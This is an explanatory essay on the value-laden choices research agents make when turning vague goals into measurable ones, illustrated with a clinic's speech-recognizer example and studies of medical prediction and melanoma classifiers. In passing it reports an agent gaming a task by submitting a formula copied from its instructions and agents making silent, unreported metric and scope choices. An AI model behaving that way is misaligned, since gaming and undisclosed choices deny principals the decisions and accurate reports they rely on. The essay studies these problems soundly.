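# Value-laden choices hidden when research agents operationalize vague goals

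## From a vague goal to something an agent can measure

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research with little human direction. It searches the literature, writes code, runs experiments and reports what it found, sometimes over many hours. The person or organization it works for, called its principal, usually states the goal in ordinary language, such as "find the best model for our patients" or "work out why this method fails on some problems". A goal like that leaves out what to measure, on whom, and what result would count as success, so the agent has to settle these questions before it can compute anything. Some of these choices are technical, but others depend on whose interests or which errors matter more. The agent may make choices of the second kind that the principal would have wanted to make, and the principal may never learn that there was a decision to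 make.

Zhuang (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, notes that the objectives people give to AI systems often capture only part of the principal's goals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to a problem that economists and legal scholars have long studied among humans, where a contract never covers everything and the people working under it fill the gaps from a surrounding structure that the contract does not spell out. An instruction with such gaps is underspecified. An agent can also have several principals at once. Anthropic, for example, counts itself, the operators who build on its Claude models and the end users as Claude's principals. The people whom a study affects may not be among the principals. A clinic's patients, for instance, usually have no say in the instructions its manager gives an agent.

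### Constructs, proxies and a chain of substitutions

Nobody can observe many of the qualities that principals want to know about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as examples. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. To study one, a researcher finds a proxy, which is something observable that plausibly goes along with the construct, such as income for socioeconomic status or changes in pupils' test scores for teacher effectiveness. Operationalization is the work of getting from the construct to something one can compute.

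Even measuring height involves assumptions. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and standing height may be the wrong quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach also retell a Human Rights Watch report that the British benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window. A worker who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The window's length and starting date, which look like programming details, affected who got money.

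People were turning vague goals into measurable ones long before agents did. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe one case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, based on six months of fieldwork with a company's data scientists. One subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, though it had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. People in the business believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the team tried to predict whether a lead's score was above or below 500. No model could do this well enough, and the company stopped the project.

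Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The team chose each proxy for a practical reason, usually the data at hand, and by the end one of the analysts explained the failure entirely in terms of the 500 cutoff. The team argued about these choices in meetings, but a research agent can go through the same sequence overnight without discussing it with anyone.

### One request, followed through its choice points

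A choice point is a place in the work where the instructions do not settle which of several defensible options to take. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for long tasks. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. Written plans were of limited help because they left open which directions to pursue, which hypotheses to put first and how to resolve ambiguities. One interviewee described "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five ways but picked one as a matter of taste and did not mention it.

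Suppose the manager of a clinic wants software that turns spoken consultations into text, and asks an agent to pick the best speech recognizer. (The clinic is invented; the studies below are not.)

The agent must first choose a subproblem. "Best" could refer to accuracy, cost, speed, the privacy of recordings or the time doctors save. The request doesn't rule out any of these, and an agent that goes straight to accuracy has already dropped the others. Suh and colleagues illustrate their software with a scenario in which an agent investigating why a technique fails lists six research directions and pursues three, and the researcher learns of this choice the next morning.

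An agent that has chosen to measure accuracy must still decide whether to count every word or only the words a clinician would act on. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) also reports an error rate that counts only drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. On 57 mock primary-care consultations, MedASR, a recognizer trained for physicians' dictation, had an overall error rate of 42.8%, while the other three systems had rates between 19.1% and 22.7%. On medical terms, MedASR's rate was 24.5%, the second lowest of the four, and the others ranged from 23.4% to 26.9%. An agent would therefore reject MedASR if it used the overall rate, but keep it as a candidate if it used the rate for medical terms.

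Choosing the construct still leaves choices about how to measure it. If the software writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine", it gets one of the two words right, but Behling counts the whole name as a miss, reasoning that half credit makes no sense when the transcript names the wrong drug. Someone also has to decide which words are medical. Behling's list, built largely from Canadian drug registers and American diagnosis codes, leaves out laboratory terms because no source had a suitable licence.

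The agent also has to choose data, and with them a population. It tends to use existing recordings, which come from particular people. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of how to evaluate AI systems that write clinical notes, reports that most published evaluations looked mainly at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Consultations with an interpreter, or with relatives who speak for the patient, remain only partly examined. If the clinic has many of those, even a careful comparison on public data may be a poor guide to how the systems would perform there.

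### Combining the results: two recognizers and two accents

Now suppose the agent has good data from the clinic itself. The patients all speak about the same amount, 90% of them with accent 1 and 10% with accent 2. The agent tests two speech recognizers and records how often each gets a sentence right.

| | Accent 1 (90% of patients) | Accent 2 (10% of patients) | Average over all patients | Plain average of the two groups | Worse-served group |
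|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 60% | 88.8% | 76% | 60% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 87.2% | 84% | 80% |

Average accuracy over all patients is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 60 = 88.8 for model A and 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 = 87.2 for model B. A is better on this measure, but B is much better on accuracy for the worse-served group, at 80 versus 60.

Of 1,000 sentences, 900 are in accent 1 and 100 are in accent 2. Model A gets 72 of the accent 1 sentences and 40 of the accent 2 sentences wrong, for a total of 112. Model B gets 108 and 20 wrong, for a total of 128. Switching from A to B adds 36 errors for the majority and removes 20 for the minority. Whether that is a good trade depends on how one weighs a small loss for each of many people against a large gain for a few. The goal "pick the best model" doesn't specify that weighting, and more test recordings would only make the percentages more precise.

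The choice of test data can also decide which model scores higher, before anyone chooses how to combine the scores. Model A leads by 4 points on accent 1 and trails by 20 on accent 2, so if *p* is the share of accent-2 speech in the test, A has the higher average only when 4(1 − *p*) > 20*p*, that is, when *p* is below one sixth. An agent that builds a test set with equal numbers of recordings from each accent, perhaps out of habit, gets the plain average of the two groups, 76 for A and 84 for B, and recommends B.

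Measurements on real recognizers show a milder version of the conflict. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested twelve recognizers on role-played customer calls in fourteen English accents. Parakeet v3 had a lower average error rate than the older Parakeet v2, 9.2% against 9.6%. On Chinese-accented English, which both handled worst, v3 had the higher error rate, 12.9% against 12.6%, though the group had only eleven speakers and the difference may be due to chance. A buyer free to choose among all twelve could satisfy both rules with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which had the lowest average error rate (8.3%) and whose error rate on its worst accent (11.1%) was lower than any other recognizer's on its own worst accent. A clinic whose patients mostly speak Indian English would still do better with Phi-4 Multimodal, which had an error rate of 9.4% on that accent against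 Qwen's 10.3%.

Some choices in the same study are purely technical. When Beck and colleagues cut the recordings into fixed 60-second pieces instead of splitting them at pauses, the ranking of the two Parakeet versions reversed, with v2 now having the lower average error (9.4%, against 12.1% for v3). The clinic's manager doesn't need an opinion on how to cut the audio, because someone can settle the question by finding out how the clinic's software will do it.

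### Thresholds, stopping and the report

Suppose the agent adds a minimum standard. If it requires 88% accuracy overall, only model A passes. If it requires 75% for every group of patients, only model B passes. If it requires 85% for every group, neither passes, and the agent should recommend buying nothing yet. All three standards are reasonable. Suh and colleagues describe a similar step in an imagined overnight run, where the agent adopts a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers, and it also narrows six families of models to two. The researcher comes back to 46 experiments and 166 reports, with both decisions somewhere in the transcript.

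The agent must also decide when it has done enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment about resources and about what counts as an adequate answer. In the clinic, an agent that stops once it has the overall averages never discovers that results differ between accents, so it cannot raise the question.

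The last step is the report. The statement "Model A is the more accurate, at 88.8%" is true, but a manager who reads it won't learn about the 60% or the rule that made A the winner, and has no reason to ask about either.

### Tasks with a fixed score and open-ended tasks

Many tests of research agents leave the agent few of these choices because someone made them beforehand. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 tasks of this kind in *Beyond Final Scores*. Each task came with an objective, a working but deliberately mediocre starting program, an expert's solution for comparison, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and an automatic checker that scored the result from 0 to 1. The agent had to raise that score. Whoever wrote the checker had already decided what "better" meant, and anyone who doubts that decision can read the checker.

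Open-ended tasks lack a checker, so the agent has to decide what would count as an answer. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 tasks from published research, 70 of them open-ended. In the open-ended tasks, the agent receives the established view and the puzzle it leaves, but gets no signal from its environment about whether it is getting closer. The other 30 have a target, either a computable metric or the best published human result. The division partly follows the kind of question. Tasks about why an effect occurs, or how to reconcile two conflicting results, appear only in the open-ended set because they do not end in a checkable number. Because the two sets differ in this way, Fei and colleagues report them separately and do not compare them.

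They ran eight combinations of model and software on every task, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge, calibrated against human experts, checked the runs for 45 kinds of failure. One was choosing a metric that does not reflect the true research objective, which the judge found in 68.1% of runs. The rate varied little between systems, from 64% to 74%. In their worked example, the agent was studying the adoption of digital technology by small British firms. The original paper measured prediction error, but the agent measured the gap in adoption between firms of different sizes.

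The 68.1% figure is probably too high as a measure of how often agents choose badly. It covers both kinds of task, and in the open-ended ones the agent never saw the published result, so it could not have known that it was supposed to measure prediction error. Some of what the judge marked as failure may be a defensible reading of a loose question that differed from the original researchers' reading. The figure is better evidence that a loosely worded question leaves an agent room to measure something other than what the people who posed it had in mind.

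*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) similarly distinguishes execution, where a person gives the agent a fairly concrete objective and the agent can check each step, from research, where the objective is underspecified and feedback is sparse and noisy. In practice, an agent can mistake research for execution. The clinic's request is open-ended, but word error rate is a familiar metric with public leaderboards, and once the agent adopts it, the rest of the job looks like a task with a fixed score.

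Gaming and plain error are easy to confuse with this failure. In gaming, the agent raises its score without doing the work. One agent that Fei and colleagues tested was supposed to learn a solution from data, but it submitted a formula it had found in the task's instructions. A plain error is wrong by anyone's standard. For example, one of Suh and colleagues' interviewees came across a sample limit of 20 instead of 2,000 by accident. An agent that recommends model A to the clinic has done neither, because its arithmetic is correct and a reasonable manager might have made the same choice.

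## When a choice carries values and when the principal has approved it

The clinic's agent made a choice that more testing could not have settled when it recommended model A, and the manager never got to decide. If either of those facts were different, there would be little to object to. Few people would mind an agent choosing how to split audio files, and a manager who picks A after seeing the results for both accents has made a decision that was theirs to make.

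A test for hidden value choices therefore has to check two things. The first is whether the choice is value-laden, meaning that facts and method can't settle it because it depends on whose interests or which errors matter more. The second is whether the principal has approved it, by making it, accepting it on hearing of it, or knowingly leaving it to the agent. Philosophers of science have argued about the first question since at least the 1950s. They were writing about human scientists, but most of their analysis also applies to agents.

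### Rudner's argument from the cost of mistakes

People who thought that science involves value judgments used to point out that someone has to decide to do science at all, that someone has to pick the problems, and that scientists are human and have biases. Their opponents could answer that all of this happens outside the scientific method, or ought to. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found the old arguments too weak and offered one about the method itself:

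1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner supports step 4 with two examples from factory testing. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we would settle for less certainty before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

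Rudner did not say that scientists weigh these consequences knowingly. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought of the problem that way. He wrote that making such decisions without noticing them leaves an essential part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control".

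A short calculation turns step 4 into a number. Suppose the clinic's software marks drug names that it may have misheard, so that a doctor can check them. Marking a name that was right is a false positive, which wastes a little of the doctor's time; call its cost C_FP. Leaving a wrong name unmarked is a false negative, with cost C_FN. If *p* is the probability that a name is wrong, marking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Marking is the cheaper option when

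*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. The formula follows from the rule of choosing the act with the greater expected value, which Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. The same rule applies to Rudner's drug, except that the dangerous mistake there is accepting the hypothesis. If wrongly accepting that the drug is safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability that the drug is safe must exceed 0.99 to justify accepting the hypothesis.

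Suppose the software correctly estimates that, in a batch of 1,000 drug names, 20 have a 30% chance of being wrong, 80 have a 5% chance, and the other 900 have a 0.2% chance, which makes about 12 errors in all. With a threshold of 0.10, the doctor checks 20 names and finds about 6 errors. With a threshold of 0.01, the doctor checks 100 names and finds about 10. The extra 80 checks find about 4 more errors, with 19 needless checks for each. Facts about speech recognition can't determine whether those extra checks are worthwhile. An agent that sets the threshold at 0.5 because that seems neutral would mark no names in this batch, and it has treated missing a wrong name as no worse than marking a correct one.

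### Judgments made in the middle of a study

The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He considered this risk only at the end of a study, when the scientist draws a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found it at earlier stages too, in research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats.

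The researchers have to choose a significance level, which determines how much more cancer the dosed rats must have than the undosed ones before the difference counts as an effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more misses. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, and misses lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. A better study would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study with 200 rats costs roughly $3 million, according to Douglas. Most researchers weigh none of this and take the level from the tradition of their field or from their statistics software.

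Counting tumors involves a similar choice. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides, from a study Dow Chemical's toxicologists published in 1978, three times and got different numbers each time. A contractor assembled the last group, seven experts, in 1990 at the paper industry's request. They could not agree, so they voted, and their count led Maine to relax its rules. Calling more borderline growths malignant catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep a pathologist's leaning toward one error or the other from favoring either side, but the high doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the experts could tell.

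Scientists also disagreed about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The rat data fit either view. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

Douglas argues that the people who use the results can't do the weighing themselves, because they never see these choices. A regulator who reads a tumor count doesn't know how many slides were borderline. Similarly, if the agent throws out unintelligible recordings before it calculates accuracy, and most of them come from patients with accent 2, the clinic's manager won't know. This part of the philosophical debate matters most for research agents, since they make nearly all their decisions between receiving the instruction and delivering the report.

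Douglas also limits the argument in ways that spare an agent many needless questions. Inductive risk doesn't matter when an error is extremely unlikely, or when it would have no effect outside the field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams. The consequences of an error may influence how much evidence we demand, but they aren't evidence themselves, and wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it.

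### Mixed claims

Inductive risk shrinks as the evidence improves. Some value judgments would remain even with perfect evidence, because they are part of what the words mean. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, gives the example "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" and calls such statements mixed claims. A claim is mixed if it is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation, and if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (Prudential values concern what is good for the person whose life it is.)

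Psychologists have measured well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, and as good functioning. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. An agent asked whether higher pay improves well-being could therefore answer yes or no depending on which survey it downloaded.

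The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such judgments out of science. In Alexandrova's reconstruction, researchers would state the definition as a condition: if well-being means functioning well over a whole life, then happiness can sometimes get in its way. They could say this without endorsing the definition. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to use. Using the community's own definition doesn't help, because people in one community disagree. Using every definition is impossible, since some theories define well-being as knowledge of God or a meditative state. Handing the question to philosophers or voters doesn't work well either, because smaller versions of it arise throughout a study, for example when a researcher has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Researchers also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists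 believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what growing up in institutions does to orphans.

Alexandrova would keep mixed claims but set three rules for their use. Researchers should make the value judgments in their measures explicit. They should check whether the finding holds under rival definitions. If it doesn't, they should choose a definition through a discussion that includes the people the research will affect. The model is a consultation held between 2010 and 2012, in which the UK's Office for National Statistics published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing.

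An agent can check with little effort whether different readings of a goal change the result, though it can't hold a national consultation. If the clinic's agent tries three reasonable readings of "best" and the same recognizer ranks first under each, the manager doesn't need to choose among the readings.

### Four meanings of "value-laden"

People who argue about whether some choice is value-laden often mean different things by it. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four relations that a choice can have to values:

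- Values can justify the choice. Funding research on the virus that causes COVID-19, rather than a count of the ants in someone's backyard, is defensible because human health matters.
- Values can motivate the person who chooses. Ward imagines a parasitologist who studies chestnut blight because it devastated her hometown.
- Someone's values can cause the choice. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, worried about the historical exclusion of female animals and women, began encouraging researchers to report data by sex. Scientists who follow this guidance may not share the worry or even know of it.
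- The choice can affect things that people value, as when modelers' decisions change a forecast of coastal flooding and with it the evacuation orders.

The first part of the test is mainly about justification. A choice is value-laden if no one could defend it against the alternatives without saying whose interests or which errors matter more. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, similarly reads the argument from inductive risk as a claim that scientists need values to justify certain choices. The choice's effect on things people value also matters, because a choice that makes no difference to anyone isn't worth a principal's time.

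The test does not need to include motives, so nobody has to settle whether an AI system has any. Causes are useful mainly for tracing where a choice came from. For example, an agent that adopts a popular metric also adopts the priorities of the people who designed it, and the clinic may not share those priorities.

Ward also considers whether a scientist who faces several equally defensible options could keep values out of the choice by tossing a coin. Ward replies that this does nothing about the consequences, and that a person who tosses a coin has given up on justifying the choice. This applies to agents too, because language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same agent may settle on different metrics. Even if the metric is chosen by chance, it still affects whether the patients with accent 2 get the worse recognizer.

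### Reporting the facts and leaving the values to others

Jeffrey rejected the first step of Rudner's argument. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let the people who act on those probabilities decide. His main reason is that the seriousness of a mistake depends on how the hypothesis is used. Suppose a test makes it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children, and neither use is part of the hypothesis. A scientific law has so many uses that no single threshold could suit them all.

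Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. That doesn't seem to follow, because one can have a degree of confidence in something without accepting any further claim about it. The rat liver study is a better answer to Jeffrey, because there the probability itself depends on how the pathologists classified the borderline slides.

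Jeffrey's advice would still have worked rather well for the clinic. The agent could have added a few lines reporting each model's accuracy on each accent and left the choice to the manager.

It works less well when the agent needs a single metric to do the job. Suppose the clinic wants the agent to train a recognizer instead of choosing one. The agent has to train it to improve on some metric, so it has already made the choice by the time there are results to report. If it uses average accuracy, it may end up with something like model A, and if it uses accuracy for the worse-served group, with something like model B. Jeffrey contrasts a gambler, who can adjust the size of a bet to fit a degree of belief, with a skater who tries thin ice and "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". With two candidate metrics, the agent could sensibly train a recognizer for each and hand over both, but with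 twenty this would be too expensive.

Gregor Betz, whom Ward counts among the defenders of value-free science, recommends hedging. Scientists can give ranges instead of single figures, run several models, vary the significance level and attach conditions to their findings. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the everyday facts policymakers already rely on, such as that plutonium is toxic. The agent would then report two true findings that a manager can act on: A is better if every patient counts equally, and B is better if the worst-served group comes first.

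Eight choices with two options each give 256 combinations of conditions, which is too many to show. The agent has to pick a few, and then it faces the problem that Alexandrova raised for Nagel. It can shorten the list considerably by mentioning only the conditions that would change the recommendation. But if the manager's form has one box for "accuracy", the agent has to enter a single number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers partly by looking at the form in which they must communicate their results. The same consideration applies to an agent that has to put one figure on a leaderboard or dashboard. It can add a note, but many readers will see only the figure.

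Both replies are good advice about what to put in a report, and an agent that followed them would avoid many hidden choices. They help much less with the choices an agent has to make before it has anything to report.

### What counts as approval

To approve a choice, a principal has to know that it exists. They should also know the main alternatives and roughly who gains and who loses under each. Otherwise, they may be agreeing to something else.

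Explicit approval is the easy case. The manager tells the agent to count every patient equally, or reads about both accents and picks A.

A principal also approves a choice by knowingly delegating it. If the manager has heard that speech recognizers do worse on some accents and tells the agent to decide how much weight to give this, the agent has permission to make that value-laden choice. It would be tiresome for the agent to keep coming back to ask.

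Sometimes an agent has good reason to think that the principal would approve a choice. If the manager has spent years improving care for immigrants, B is a safe guess, but the manager still hasn't approved it. Nobody else checks the agent's prediction, and if it is wrong, the manager may never find out. The agent should therefore always tell the manager about the choice, and its confidence should influence whether it asks first or discloses the choice afterwards.

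Silence is the weakest of the four. It is evidence of approval only if the person knew what they could object to. A manager who doesn't reply to a report that gives only the overall averages hasn't approved anything about accents.

Alexandrova describes two dangers in well-being research that help show what goes wrong without approval. One is imposition, where researchers bring in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, where researchers fail to notice that they have made a value judgment. An agent that silently picks A for a manager who would have picked A has imposed nothing, but it was inattentive, and its next silent choice may be one the manager would reject.

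### Four hard cases

**"Use your judgment"** delegates technical choices to the agent. Whether it also covers a value-laden choice depends on what the principal could foresee. If the manager said it after seeing the accuracy figures for both accents, the agent may choose. If the manager said it at the outset, while imagining a choice between brands of software, it probably doesn't extend to deciding which patients get worse service. Ward asks a related question about coin tossing, whether a good reason for using a procedure is also a good reason for the particular choice it produces. Someone who approves a way of deciding hasn't approved every outcome, especially one they didn't know was possible.

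An agent that justifies word error rate as the field's standard metric is relying on what other people accepted, often for other purposes. Wide use is decent evidence that a metric is practical, and Douglas does not deny that conventional significance levels have worked reasonably well. But Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the three usual significance levels, and Alexandrova adds that a scientist who follows an established procedure has taken on its founders' value judgments, knowingly or not. Whether the principal has approved the metric therefore depends largely on what the principal knows about it. A speech researcher who asks for a comparison of recognizers knows what word error rate leaves out and expects the agent to use it, which comes close to knowingly delegating the choice, whereas the clinic's manager may never have heard of the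 metric.

Suppose the agent sends a 20-page plan with a line on page 14 saying that it will rank the recognizers by average accuracy, and the manager replies "looks good". The manager bears some responsibility for not reading carefully, but whether the result reflects what the manager wants matters more for the test, and the reply is almost no evidence of that. The line also doesn't present the ranking rule as a choice, since it gives no alternative or consequence. An agent can write a long plan with almost no effort, but a person needs an afternoon to read one, so it is fair to expect the agent to put the two or three choices that matter at the top.

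**The principal's values may harm other people.** The manager sees both sets of figures and picks A because patients with accent 2 bring in little money. The choice is value-laden and the principal has approved it, so it passes the test. It may still be unfair, and in some places unlawful. The manager's approval shows only that the agent didn't make the decision behind the manager's back. The patients have not approved it. Alexandrova's rule about consulting the people affected is meant for situations like this one, and Douglas assumes that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everybody else. An agent that names the group that would be harmed makes it harder for the manager to overlook them. The test for hidden choices doesn't address whether the agent should also refuse.

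### Applying the test to each kind of choice

An agent makes far too many choices to analyze each one this way, but it can rule most of them out quickly. If switching to another option would not change the recommendation or who benefits from it, the agent can make the choice itself. If it would, the agent should check whether a fact could settle the choice, as with the length of the audio pieces. Choices that remain after these two checks are usually value-laden.

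| Choice | Usually | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which subproblem to pursue | Value-laden | The principal named the question, or the budget covers all of them |
| What quality to measure | Value-laden | Every reasonable reading gives the same answer |
| How to measure it | Technical | The measure works less well for some people than for others |
| Which data to use | Technical | The data leave out people whom the decision will affect |
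| How to combine the results | Value-laden | One option is best for every group |
| Where to set a threshold | Value-laden | Nobody will act on the result, or the law fixes the standard |
| When to stop | Technical | The remaining work would have covered a particular group or risk |
| What to put in the report | Technical for wording, value-laden for omissions | The omitted result could not change the principal's mind |

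The choice of subproblem is at the top of the table because it matters to a principal whose agent makes it, even if it comes before the study and is therefore extra-scientific, as the critics whom Rudner describes would say. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes execution-level roles, where a machine searches for a way to reach a goal that people set, from agenda-setting roles, where it helps determine which questions are worth pursuing. AI systems in science have mostly had execution-level roles, but developers are now building systems for agenda-setting, and these need some standard of what is worth pursuing. SciMuse's developers had 110 research group leaders rate how interesting they found thousands of machine-generated ideas, then trained models to predict the ratings. Other systems predict which combinations of concepts will be highly cited. A question that matters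 a great deal to a clinic's patients could score poorly on both interest and predicted citations.

The threshold formula helps explain why evidence can't settle this choice. Jeffrey in effect applies it to a passage in Plato where Socrates defends inquiry even though it may fail. If knowledge is valuable enough compared with the wasted effort, inquiry is rational even at a one in a thousand chance of success. An agent with six possible directions can estimate how likely each is to work, but it can't calculate what each answer would be worth to the principal, so it can't rank them.

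Principals often believe that they have approved the subproblem because they stated the goal. The manager who asked for the "best" recognizer would probably be surprised to learn that the agent had considered privacy and dropped it in the first minute. With thresholds, by contrast, the principal often knows that there is one but has never connected it with how serious each kind of error is. One sentence is usually enough to make the connection, for instance that under the current setting a missed drug error counts as no worse than a wasted check.

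Omissions from the report are the hardest choices to approve, because a principal can't consent to leaving something out without knowing about it. If the report omits a choice the agent made earlier, that choice also remains unapproved, however sensible it was, unless the principal settled it beforehand.

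## Medical prediction: which patients the metric counts

Many American health systems run care programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. The software's makers had to choose a proxy for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used product that predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

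The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients for enrollment if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enroll them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

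The software did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. The problem was that cost reflected need differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but people may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Earlier research had also found that discrimination and mistrust reduce the care that Black patients receive. Patients who go without care cost little, so the software gave them low scores.

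To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better software would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation brought in sicker Black patients from below the cutoff but no sicker White ones, and it used patients' actual illnesses, which real software would have to predict.

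A second experiment gives a more realistic range. The researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
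| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting its own target, cost or illness, so accuracy can't determine which one to use. If the hospital wants to reach its sickest patients, the data show that cost is a poor proxy. But the programs are also meant to save money, and a hospital that cares mostly about savings has a reason to predict cost. Deciding whether a care program is for saving money, preventing emergencies or treating the most illness is a value judgment that belonged to the hospital.

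Nothing in the study suggests that the hospital knowingly gave that answer. The software's stated purpose was to predict health needs. Its manufacturer probably hadn't considered the consequences either. After hearing about the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

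Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Four instructions for a melanoma classifier

A doctor who wants a predictive model can ask a machine-learning engineering agent to build one. The agent takes a dataset and a written request, then writes, runs and revises code, keeping the version that predicts best on data reserved for checking. The result is a pipeline, the complete code that turns raw data into predictions. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) examined whether doctors without technical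 training could rely on such agents. MLE-bench, the usual benchmark for these agents, includes 14 medical tasks among its 75, but it can't answer this question because it generally ranks solutions by a single score and its melanoma images have no skin-tone labels.

Richter and colleagues tested two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on separating malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The training data were over 17,000 images with skin-tone labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how it responds to ultraviolet light. The test set was a separate collection of 656 images that the agents never saw. It is balanced between light and dark skin, with matched diagnoses, and a panel of three dermatologists had already classified its images.

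The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fairness measure was the difference in AUC between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results.

The shortest of the four instructions was a dermatologist's request for a model that classifies lesions as malignant or benign. Another added "Be fair towards skin tone." A third also named the metric, asking for a minimal AUC gap between light and dark skin without compromising overall performance. The most detailed one also suggested methods, such as filtering the images or giving some groups more weight in training. Each agent ran seven times on each instruction, for 56 runs in total, and Richter and colleagues read the resulting code.

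| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No pipeline read the skin-tone column or computed a fairness metric | About half used skin tone as an input; none tried to improve fairness |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | The same as for the plain request | Used skin tone as an input; reweighted malignant and benign images regardless of skin tone |
| Metric named | 3 of 7 correctly monitored fairness and tried to improve it | Much the same, but 2 of 7 also reported AUC for each group |
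| Methods suggested | All 7 monitored fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 gave skin-tone groups different weights |

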